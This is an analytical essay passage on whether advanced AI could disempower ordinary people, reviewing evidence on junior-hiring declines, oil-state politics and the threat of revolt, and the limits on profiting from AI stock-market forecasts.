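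Restrepo agrees with Korinek and Suh that if AI can do all essential work, workers receive a shrinking share of a growing economy. For the four-step story, this matters more than the level of wages, because workers might live better than today and still lose most of their economic importance.

Average pay might not reveal a collapse in labour income while it happens. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) points out that a job is a bundle of tasks, and that people keep a job as long as it has a core task machines can't do. As automation spreads, fewer such jobs remain, and total labour income can collapse even if the people who still have jobs earn as much as before. So it makes sense to look for early effects in the number of jobs as well as in wages.

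### The missing junior hires

The most detailed evidence comes from the US payroll records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other businesses. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, meaning how easily a language model could do their tasks. Software developers and customer service workers are among the more exposed, and stock clerks and home health aides are among the less exposed.

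AI has not caused a general loss of jobs in these firms. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment rose by about 6 percent. Even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4 percent.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs is now 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. There is no similar pattern among older workers.

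The gap arose because firms hired fewer beginners, not because they fired people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large where exposure to AI was highest as where it was lowest. Base pay changed little, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from conversations with Anthropic's Claude to study what people use AI for. Employment fell for young workers in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to the AI. In occupations where users mostly get its help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. One possible reason is that AI has learned what textbooks teach, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down.

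The timing has other possible explanations. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Remote work may make it harder to train beginners. The pandemic also disrupted the education of people who are now in their early twenties.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell by about 18 percentage points more in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. The gap hardly changed when they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates or left out computer occupations, and it changed only slightly when they left out technology firms. Adjusting for remote work reduced the gap to about 15 points, but other researchers who used online professional profiles and job advertisements found that remote work explained much more of it.

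Earlier over-hiring explains part of the drop in young people's employment in exposed occupations. Their employment rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, and has since dropped by about 30. The first 13 points of that drop only reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 came afterwards. The decline also continued long after interest rates had peaked.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap halved to about 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, and they could no longer rule out chance. The data can't distinguish between two explanations. The job market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be best at the kind of work graduates do, in which case adjusting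 for education removes part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

A more serious problem is that national data show a much smaller gap. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points at ADP's clients but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey result was also compatible with no difference. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms relative to small ones. In their summary of the new results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the mismatch is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that recent changes to the survey's population weights account for part of it. They describe their findings as patterns and don't claim that AI caused them.

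Some studies find almost no effect on jobs or wages. In 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found that the mix of US occupations had changed only slightly faster in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release than it did during the spread of the internet. The shift had also begun before ChatGPT. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. In their 2025 paper, they reported no significant effect on either in any of the occupations and ruled out effects of more than 1 percent. AI users saved about 3 percent of their working time, but very little of that gain was passed on to them as higher pay.

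These results conflict less with the payroll study than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large change for them barely moves the total. Research on people who already have jobs can easily miss graduates nobody hired. The Danish surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, when AI tools were mostly chatbots that couldn't carry out long tasks alone.

### The job market in late 2026

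The US unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the number of people working or looking for work shrank by 178,000. Analysts had expected employers to add about 90,000 jobs. Hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so pay lost value.

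Slow job growth can reflect low immigration as well as AI. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker said that net immigration was close to zero, so the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising. Rainey quotes another economist who thought that employers were running out of people to hire. Employers wouldn't have that problem if AI had made most workers unnecessary.

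Layoff announcements give a more direct but less reliable measure. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's figures. That was 21 percent of all cuts, and 160 percent more than a year earlier. Yet total announced cuts for those months fell by 41 percent from a year earlier, to 692,510, as Blumenfeld (2026) reported in *Challenger Report*.

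The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely by month. They cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The employers citing AI in November included consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology firms. Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 AI-related layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, points out that this includes only cases where a company announced cuts and named AI as the reason. It leaves out firms that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave, which is how the ADP firms have adjusted. Companies can also name AI when their real reason is to cut costs, or cut staff to pay for AI that doesn't yet do those people's work. Goldman's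 model put the net loss in June at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, which is very small in a country with roughly 160 million jobs.

AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction jobs connected with data centres have grown by 319,000 more since 2022 than the general trend in construction would suggest. That is larger than the layoff count, but the two numbers measure different things. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished, and they do little to help junior programmers.

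The effects so far are small partly because most workplaces don't use AI. According to the Census Bureau survey that Goldman cites, 25 percent of US business establishments used AI in late 2026, and another 28.2 percent expected to within six months. Among computing and publishing firms, the share was above 60 percent. Individual use is more common. Surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found that close to half of US workers had adopted AI by 2025. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot saves some time, but a company has to reorganise its work before it can do without the employee.

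Goldman forecasts that AI could displace about one in 11 workers, and that many of the layoffs will come in a recession, because companies have often delayed automation cuts until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank expects the present "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). People who lose their jobs to AI already seem to take about five weeks longer to find new work, and workers aged 35 and over suffer most (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

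Even if the forecast is right, one in 11 is far short of the story's first step, in which AI takes over most paid tasks. Displaced workers can also find other jobs, so unemployment wouldn't necessarily rise by nine percentage points.

### What would show the change speeding up

By the end of 2026, the first step had begun for some groups of workers but not for the workforce as a whole. AI is probably one reason young people struggle to get started in occupations exposed to it, though nobody knows how much of the difficulty it explains. The evidence doesn't show that AI has noticeably lowered total employment or average wages. That is only moderately reassuring, because the AI systems and business habits the studies describe are changing quickly.

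The unemployment rate would be a poor early warning because it can fall when people give up looking for work, as it did in November, and rise in an ordinary recession. A better sign would be a gap among experienced workers like the one among beginners. Experience seems to protect people so far, and if it stopped doing so, AI would be replacing knowledge that doesn't come from textbooks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes monthly employment figures by age and occupation that would show such a gap. In its data, employment of home health aides aged 22 to 25 has grown faster than that of older aides. If young workers did badly in jobs like that too, AI would be an unlikely cause.

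A rise in departures from jobs exposed to AI would mean that firms had gone from hiring fewer people to cutting existing staff. The national surveys would also need to start showing what the payroll records show. If output recovers after the next recession but companies don't rehire for the positions they cut, Goldman's explanation for the delay will look right.

Total output and the labour share would show whether workers as a whole were losing. In the worked example, a fall in the human share of tasks from 60 to 50 percent lowers average wages unless output grows by at least 20 percent. Lichtenberg judges that AI still looks more like an investment boom than a productivity revolution. If AI displaced workers widely before productivity improved, wages would fall even without AGI. If output grew quickly while the labour share dropped, most workers might feel better off, even as a growing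 part of national income went to the owners of AI.

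## Would people who are not needed as workers lose political power?

If AI took over most paid work, people could still live comfortably on investments or state payments. The four-step story assumes they would lose their influence anyway, because governments mainly look after people they need. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) develops this argument furthest. The "intelligence curse" is their term for governments and companies losing their incentive to invest in people once machines can do the thinking. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

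### What governments need from people

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, do the country's work and fight its wars.
2. Sufficiently capable AI could supply the money, the work and the armed force without most of those citizens.
3. Governments do less for people they don't need.
4. So as AI replaces people, governments will have less reason to serve them.

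Some historical evidence supports the idea that governments are more responsive to people they need. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, who argued that states developed more inclusive institutions because rulers relied on their people for money and soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments had to invest in education to develop their economies, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. Governments also depend on everyday cooperation, such as most people paying their taxes without being forced to. And since soldiers and police officers have families and neighbours, a government that badly mistreats the public risks losing the support of its own forces.

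Citizens can also remove their rulers by voting or revolting, a kind of influence that Drago and Laine treat separately. Replacing workers doesn't abolish elections, so lost tax revenue could explain why a government would neglect its citizens, but not, by itself, why they would become powerless.

Some people reply that certain jobs will always be safe because customers want a human being. Parents, for example, may always prefer human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that this preference won't protect teachers' jobs if nobody pays for the schools, and that a government has little reason to pay for them if it gains nothing from educated workers.

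Rich countries are not close to this yet. In 2022, corporate taxes from companies of every kind supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when rich countries' budgets begin to look like those of oil states.

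### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Oil states are the closest historical test of this question. A rentier state is funded by income from a resource rather than taxes on its people's work. In the classic cases, few people work to produce the resource, foreigners buy it, and the money goes straight to the government. AI companies also need few workers relative to their revenue. But many of their customers live in the same country, and shareholders have a claim on the profits before the state does.

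In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 (most authoritarian) to 10 (most democratic) and compared the scores with the country's fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He adjusted for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's own earlier score. Countries with more oil were less democratic. On his estimates, fuel exports worth 45 percent of GDP, roughly the level in Angola and Nigeria, lowered the score by about 1.6 points. Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but other commodities did not. That difference fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the income from crops goes to private sellers.

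Ross considered three explanations and found at least some support for each. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people feel less need to demand a say. It can also spend more on soldiers and police. Finally, growth based on oil may not create the skilled jobs that give workers bargaining power against an elite. This third explanation is the closest to the worry about AI. But the link between taxes and representation is disputed. Ross quotes John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who found that heavy taxes there had caused revolts but little pressure for democracy.

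Comparing countries with each other can also mislead. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when it found oil, so its lack of democracy may have older causes. A stricter method compares each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he tried this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) applied the same principle to data from 1800 to 2006 and found no general tendency for resources to hold back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they thought only eight might have suffered politically.

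Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often, and five times as often when the researchers counted only larger producers as oil countries. They also found the effect after 1980 when they compared each country with itself over time. Haber and Menaldo had found that most oil countries became somewhat more democratic, but had not accounted for the faster progress elsewhere.

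Andersen and Ross argue that oil started to protect dictators only in the 1970s because that was when governments gained a larger share of the profits. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies.

Ross was defending his own theory, but *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) also supports it. The study followed 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the general trend among these producers, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common and elections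 became more competitive. These countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

The pattern isn't universal. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes research by Thad Dunning which found that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Some political scientists think that events peculiar to the Middle East and North Africa explain most of the apparent worldwide link between oil and dictatorship.

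Even if Andersen and Ross are right, the evidence is only a limited guide to the effects of AI. It mostly concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies, whereas the four-step story usually begins in a democracy. The oil curse also appeared only when governments gained control of the profits. AI profits now go mainly to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. While that continues, a government still has to tax its workers, although it may have to deal with very powerful companies.

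The evidence from declining oil production is also less reassuring when applied to AI. Rulers needed their people again when the oil ran low, but Drago and Laine point out that AI doesn't run out. Oil states have always needed people to run their ministries and armies, too, but sufficiently advanced AI might do that work.

### Norway, Saudi Arabia and Oman

Oil doesn't determine a country's politics. Denmark and Saudi Arabia both produce oil, but on the 0-to-1 democracy index that Andersen and colleagues use, Denmark scored 0.92 in the early 1990s and Saudi Arabia scored 0.013 in the mid-1970s.

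Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the curse. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and already had honest officials, reliable courts and a critical press. It put its oil income into a public investment fund, which was worth over $1.7 trillion by 2025, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. In Saudi Arabia, an unelected royal family controlled the state when the oil money arrived, and could use it to stay in power. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not.

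This is good evidence that the order of events matters. But Norway also depends much less on oil than Saudi Arabia does. About 70 percent of Norway's state revenue comes from other sources, so its government still needs people who work and pay tax. Norway's institutions handled a huge windfall well, but no country's institutions have ever had to protect citizens whose work the state could do without.

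Dictatorships also treat their people very differently, as Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, illustrate with Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries had a resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person, and one man ruled each of them for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010, and most people lived in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the oil money. (A 2026 paper by Lucas Irwin and colleagues on taxing AI, *Position*, lists Oman among the countries where most citizens are abjectly poor, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

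Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to remove them, and they built schools and clinics to reduce its support. In other oil states too, secondary school enrolment was higher, by about 15 percentage points, in those that faced a mass movement trying to take over the central government than in those that faced none. Rebels who only wanted to break away had no such effect, probably because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own country.

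The rulers chose welfare over elections because welfare left them in control. Omanis gained far better lives because their government faced a threat, but they gained very little power.

### What automated armies would do to the threat of revolt

Fear may also explain why many people have the vote. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that 19th-century elites extended voting rights to prevent revolution. Handing out money would have been simpler, but people couldn't rely on the payments continuing once they could no longer threaten the government. The vote made the promise of future payments believable by giving people a share in later decisions.

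The timing of some reforms fits the theory. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points to 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. The theory also explains how democracy can fail. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, reason that democracies redistribute money, which gives the rich a motive to support a coup. This motive is stronger in more unequal societies, where the rich stand to lose more from democracy.

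Automated police and soldiers might make an elite less willing to share power, as a simplified calculation illustrates. Suppose an elite owns 100 units of wealth and would lose all of it in a successful revolt, but only 20 by sharing power. If a revolt has a 30 percent chance of success, refusing means the elite can expect to lose 30, so it shares power. If automated forces reduce that chance to 5 percent, the expected loss is only 5 and the elite refuses. With these numbers, people can win concessions only while a revolt has more than a 20 percent chance of success. The example ignores the cost of repression and anything rulers care about besides wealth.

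Automation could make a revolt less likely to succeed because obedient machines, like those in the four-step story, would not refuse orders or change sides. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a state stop protests before they grew large enough to matter.

Weapons have shifted this balance before. Drago and Laine retell an argument that bronze was so scarce in the ancient world that only a small elite in chariots could have the best weapons, which let them dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, so power spread more widely. Military AI could either concentrate power or spread it. Governments and a few companies will control it if it depends on enormous data centres and drone factories, but rebels will have it too if cheap drones and open-weight models work almost as well. Drago and Laine expect the state to have the advantage,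 which seems more likely, but nobody has shown it. Every government still relies on human soldiers and police.

Rulers who no longer feared revolt might also take back benefits they had already given. Drago and Laine think Oman-style welfare is unstable for this reason. Eibl and Hertog are more optimistic, because cutting an established programme gives opponents something to organise around. Recent experience in the Gulf slightly supports Drago and Laine's view. Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) reports Jim Krane's research on subsidy cuts and tax increases in the oil monarchies, which contradicted the academic theory that these rulers had to keep buying support. The protection that Eibl and Hertog describe works only if the government still has reason to worry about opponents.

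### Votes without jobs

In a democracy, people don't need a job to vote. Pensioners can't go on strike and rarely serve in the army, yet politicians compete for their support because they turn up at elections. If AI put most adults out of work, they would form a majority with a strong common interest, and a party that promised to tax AI and share the proceeds would have a good chance of winning.

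The usual reply is that workers protect pensioners. Workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so a government that cheated pensioners would anger people whose work it needs. That protection would disappear if hardly anyone worked. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that elections could continue but matter less as politicians came to rely on AI systems to advise them and carry out their decisions. A government that needed little from its citizens would lose less by ignoring them or restricting their rights.

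Politicians don't gain a reason to end democracy just because it becomes easier. An elected politician who needs no one's taxes still needs votes to stay in office. For democracy to end, somebody would have to cancel elections, rig them, manipulate the voters or move the important decisions elsewhere. Under the rentier argument, citizens would find it harder to resist such a person, but the argument doesn't cover who that person would be or how they would succeed. This gap doesn't matter in a dictatorship, because people there have no vote to protect them once their labour loses its value.

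Courts, constitutions and a free press might also protect people's political power, as they did in Norway. Drago and Laine agree that democracies can break the curse, but they think few are as well run as Norway, and they note that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the 19th year in a row. They also worry that a country that spends heavily on people who produce nothing could fall behind a rival country that spends the money on AI.

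That worry may be exaggerated. If AI made a country several times richer, a decent living for everyone would cost a smaller share of its income than it does today. Elites might then have less to fear from elections. That may partly explain why oil wealth has been associated with democracy in Latin America, since a government can spend oil money on the poor without taxing the rich. But unlike state-owned oil, AI might belong to a few private owners. Taxing it would then mean taxing them, which, on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, would give them more reason to oppose democracy.

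### Income and bargaining power

Most proposed remedies would give people income, but few would give them bargaining power. *Position* argues for research on a token tax, a charge on the small units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. A 10 percent tax would raise 10 cents per dollar of use for the customer's country. This would replace some of the lost taxes on wages, but it would also make the government depend on AI instead of its citizens' work, as oil states depend on oil. A basic income would keep people out of poverty, but, like welfare in Oman, it would leave the decisions to whoever controls the payments. Public ownership stakes in AI companies could do more, depending on who controls them. A state fund like Norway's gives citizens influence only if they can vote out the government that runs it. Individually owned voting shares would give people some direct power over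 the companies, as long as courts stopped the government from taking the shares. To preserve bargaining power, Drago and Laine want AI that makes people more productive and that ordinary users control, along with stronger democratic institutions. This would work for as long as a person working with AI was worth more than AI alone, which might not be long. *Position* argues that governments should act before they lose the incentive to do so. The same deadline applies to the other remedies, since workers can demand shares or stronger voting rights most effectively while employers and governments still need them.

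## Could an AI that predicts the stock market make its owner dominant?

In some scenarios, the owners of an AI trade on its stock market forecasts until they can afford to buy influence over everything else, without waiting for machines to replace workers. Tegmark's Omegas considered this and decided that selling products would pay better. The idea is still attractive because returns compound. Someone who made 1 percent every trading day and reinvested it all would turn $1 million into about $12 million in a year, and into $1 trillion in five and a half years.

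That calculation assumes a trader can earn 1 percent on a billion dollars as easily as on a million. In real markets, no trader can do this, however clever.

### Why easy profits disappear

A share price reflects what buyers and sellers already expect. If everyone knows that a company's new drug works, its shares already cost more, and an investor gains nothing by predicting that the drug will sell well. Economists call a market efficient if its prices reflect all the available information. In such a market, nobody can expect an excess return, which is profit above the normal return for the same risk. The comparison with normal returns matters because an AI that holds shares in a good year will make money without predicting anything.

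Prices can't be perfectly efficient because research costs money, as Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected everything that research could discover, nobody would pay for research, and prices would stop reflecting it. So some profit has to remain for the people who do the research. In their model, traders keep buying information until those who have it are no better off, after paying for it, than those who don't.

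So there should always be something for an AI to find. But if every trader can do research more cheaply, more of them will do it, and competition will push the profit down towards the lower cost. A trader could keep the difference only if no one else had the cheaper method.

Something like this may have happened after ChatGPT appeared. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, last updated in October 2025), Lopez-Lira and Tang had GPT-4 judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. The headlines covered 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended. Using overnight headlines, a simulated portfolio that bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news gained an average of 0.34 percent a day before trading costs.

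Most of the price reaction to a headline happened before the portfolio could trade. The portfolio profited because prices kept drifting in the same direction for another day or two, especially for small companies and after bad news. Small companies' shares are expensive to trade, and Lopez-Lira and Tang think only firms with very low trading costs could profit from the pattern.

The profits also shrank. The Sharpe ratio measures how much more a strategy earns than safe savings, relative to how much its returns vary. This strategy's ratio was 6.54 in the last three months of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors were adopting language models and prices were adjusting faster. That fits the theory, but they couldn't observe how many traders used the method, and markets changed in many other ways over those years.

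### What a 1 percent edge is worth

Even a trader with no rivals faces market impact, the price movement that their own trades cause. Large funds split an order into many small ones, but the total still moves the price. *Agent-based models for latent liquidity and concave price impact* (2013) estimates that a firm trading just 1 percent of a stock's daily volume loses ten times as much to market impact as to fixed trading costs.

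Researchers have found that impact follows a simple rule surprisingly well:

price movement ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change. The full formula in *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) includes a multiplier of roughly 1. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) reports that the pattern holds approximately across markets, periods and trading styles, and *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) supports it with a complete survey of the Tokyo exchange. According to *The "double" square-root law* (2025), trading more slowly doesn't reduce average impact much, because impact depends mainly on how much someone trades, provided that they aren't too large a part of the market.

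Suppose an AI knows that a stock will rise by 1 percent and nobody else does. The stock's daily volatility is 2 percent, and $1 billion of it changes hands each day. The square-root rule gives the price movement by the end of the order. The earlier purchases are cheaper, so the average extra cost is about two-thirds of that movement, a ratio that *A Million Metaorder Analysis of Market Impact on the Bitcoin* (2014) cites from earlier studies. This gives:

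profit = order size × (1% − ⅔ × price movement)

| Share of daily volume | Order size | Final price movement | Average extra cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | 0.20% | 0.13% | $87,000 |
| 10% | $100 million | 0.63% | 0.42% | $580,000 |
| 25% | $250 million | 1.00% | 0.67% | $830,000 |
| 50% | $500 million | 1.41% | 0.94% | $290,000 |
| 75% | $750 million | 1.73% | 1.15% | −$1.2 million |

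The best order is 25 percent of the day's volume and earns about $0.8 million. At that size, the last share costs the full 1 percent extra, so any further shares would lose money. The owner loses two-thirds of the edge to market impact, the same fraction that *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023) derives for large orders in general. If the rule is read as giving the average cost instead of the final price, the best order is 11 percent of volume and earns $0.37 million. Both profit figures ignore the cost of selling the shares again.

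In this example, profit grows with the cube of the edge, so an AI that foresaw a 2 percent rise rather than 1 percent would earn eight times as much. But its best order would equal the stock's entire daily volume, and the rule isn't reliable for orders that large. If competition from rivals halved the edge, profit would fall by seven-eighths.

An AI that found a fresh 1 percent edge in 100 such stocks every trading day would make about $21 billion a year, but it would need some 25,000 correct predictions a year that nobody else had made. Once its orders reached the best size in every stock, more capital wouldn't increase its profits, so the fortune would grow by a similar amount each year instead of compounding.

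Borrowing doesn't remove this limit, and it adds a danger. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) points out that a trade that is profitable on average can still be impossible to hold through a crisis with borrowed money.

The Medallion fund, run by the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, is the closest real example of a machine that beats the market. Its computers look for small, short-lived patterns in prices. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports average returns of 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. At 60 percent a year, $1 million left untouched for 31 years would become about $2 trillion, but Medallion made a little over $100 billion in trading profits. Its methods didn't work as well with more money, so it stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993, later returned outsiders' money, and kept its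 size to around $10 billion by paying out its gains.

The Medallion fund shows that a secret edge can last for decades, which a strict believer in efficient markets would not expect. It made its owners billionaires, and some became major donors to both US parties, but it didn't give them control of the financial system or the country.

### Remembering prices instead of predicting them

Traders usually backtest a strategy, which means running it on old data. This works badly for language models, because their training data includes articles about what happened next. A model that seems to predict old prices may only be repeating information from that data, a problem researchers call look-ahead bias.

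*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gives an example from July 2020, when the photography company Kodak received a government loan to make drug ingredients. Someone could show a model the headline from 28 July and ask whether it is good news for the shares. But if the model was trained on the next day's papers, its training data already included the answer, because those papers reported that the shares had risen so fast that they triggered 20 automatic trading halts in one day.

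Gao and colleagues' test estimates how familiar a model is with each headline from the probability the model gives to the least predictable words. A model that has seen the text before gives even unusual words a fairly high probability. They repeated Lopez-Lira and Tang's exercise with Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, and its forecasts worked better on familiar headlines. A typical increase in familiarity strengthened the link between forecast and return by more than a third. When they used an older model on headlines published after its release, familiarity no longer made a significant difference.

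In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna directly how individual stocks had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75 percent of the time, whereas always guessing the more common direction would have scored 53 percent. For periods after its training ended, its guesses were much less accurate and may have been no better than chance.

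*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) measured how much such memories add to the returns of a simulated portfolio. It ran the same trading system in two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024. In each, holding the same five technology stocks would have earned about 25 percent. DeepSeek 3.2 beat that by 21 percentage points in 2021, a period its training data covered, and fell 1 point short in 2024. The larger of two Llama models led by 19 points in 2021 and 4 points in 2024. The test covered only five stocks and two periods, so luck may explain part of the drop, but a simple rule of buying recent winners lost only 2 points of its lead between the same periods.

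A backtest can also use future information by mistake if it gets the time of day wrong. Wang tested a rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, which pairs an evening headline with that afternoon's closing price. Tested this way, the rule earned 0.32 percent per trade, but it lost 0.07 percent per trade when it had to wait until the market next opened.

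### How AI traders have performed

Researchers avoid look-ahead bias by hiding names and dates, using only recent data, or having models predict prices that don't exist yet.

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a team from Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, manage portfolios of large Chinese stocks using data from January 2024 to April 2026. The models saw real prices, but the researchers hid the dates and replaced the company names with invented labels. To test whether models could still recognize the data, the researchers asked ten models to identify the stocks and dates. The best one got both roughly right in only 1.5 percent of cases.

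The stock index rose 37 percent over the period. Five of the ten models beat it, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus gained 85 percent. Zhu and colleagues separated the part of each model's return that came from the market as a whole, the part that came from the kinds of stock it preferred, such as volatile ones or recent winners, and the part that came from choosing particular companies. Only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from its choice of companies, by 0.2 percentage points. The other nine models lost from their choices, with Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 losing 78 points. The successful models had mostly held types of stock that did well. A conventional machine-learning program trained on price data earned slightly more than Qwen, with a much smaller loss at its worst point.

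The models in this experiment saw only prices and trading volumes, with no news or company accounts, and language models are better at reading than at finding patterns in numbers. The result therefore does not support a claim as broad as *AI cannot pick stocks*, the title under which the investment strategist Klement (2026) discussed it.

Adding news made little difference in Wang's experiment, however. Six small and mid-size models chose among 56 large US companies once a week, in simulations of the 2020 crash and recovery, the falling market of 2022 and the rising one of 2026. In 91 runs, none earned a statistically significant excess return. Two of the models did just as well when Wang removed the headlines or swapped them for another company's. Luck also had a large effect, as two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting number ended an average of 5.2 percentage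 points apart. Stronger models might do better, but Wang didn't test them.

The best evidence for real forecasting skill comes from a live experiment described in *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026). Since April 2025, a leading US model has scored about 1,000 of the largest American companies before each trading day, after searching the web and choosing what to read. Because it scores the companies before trading begins, it can't be remembering the prices that follow. By January 2026, a portfolio that always held the 20 highest-scoring stocks had gained about 50 percent, compared with 26 percent for the index. After adjusting for the market and the types of stock involved, the excess return was 0.18 percent a day.

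Luck alone would produce a result this large less than 2% of the time, though nine months in a rising market is a short test. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers bought more than the top few stocks, and the lowest-scoring stocks did no worse than average. Chen and Pu suspect this is because good news is clear, while companies and online enthusiasts obscure bad news.

This narrowness limits how much money the forecasts can make. In the worked example, an edge of 0.18 percent would justify an order of about $8.5 million in each stock and earn roughly $5,000. Trading 20 such stocks every trading day would earn about $26 million a year. That would be an excellent result for a small investment firm, but it is about 1/800 of the $21 billion earned by the imaginary AI with 100 large edges a day.

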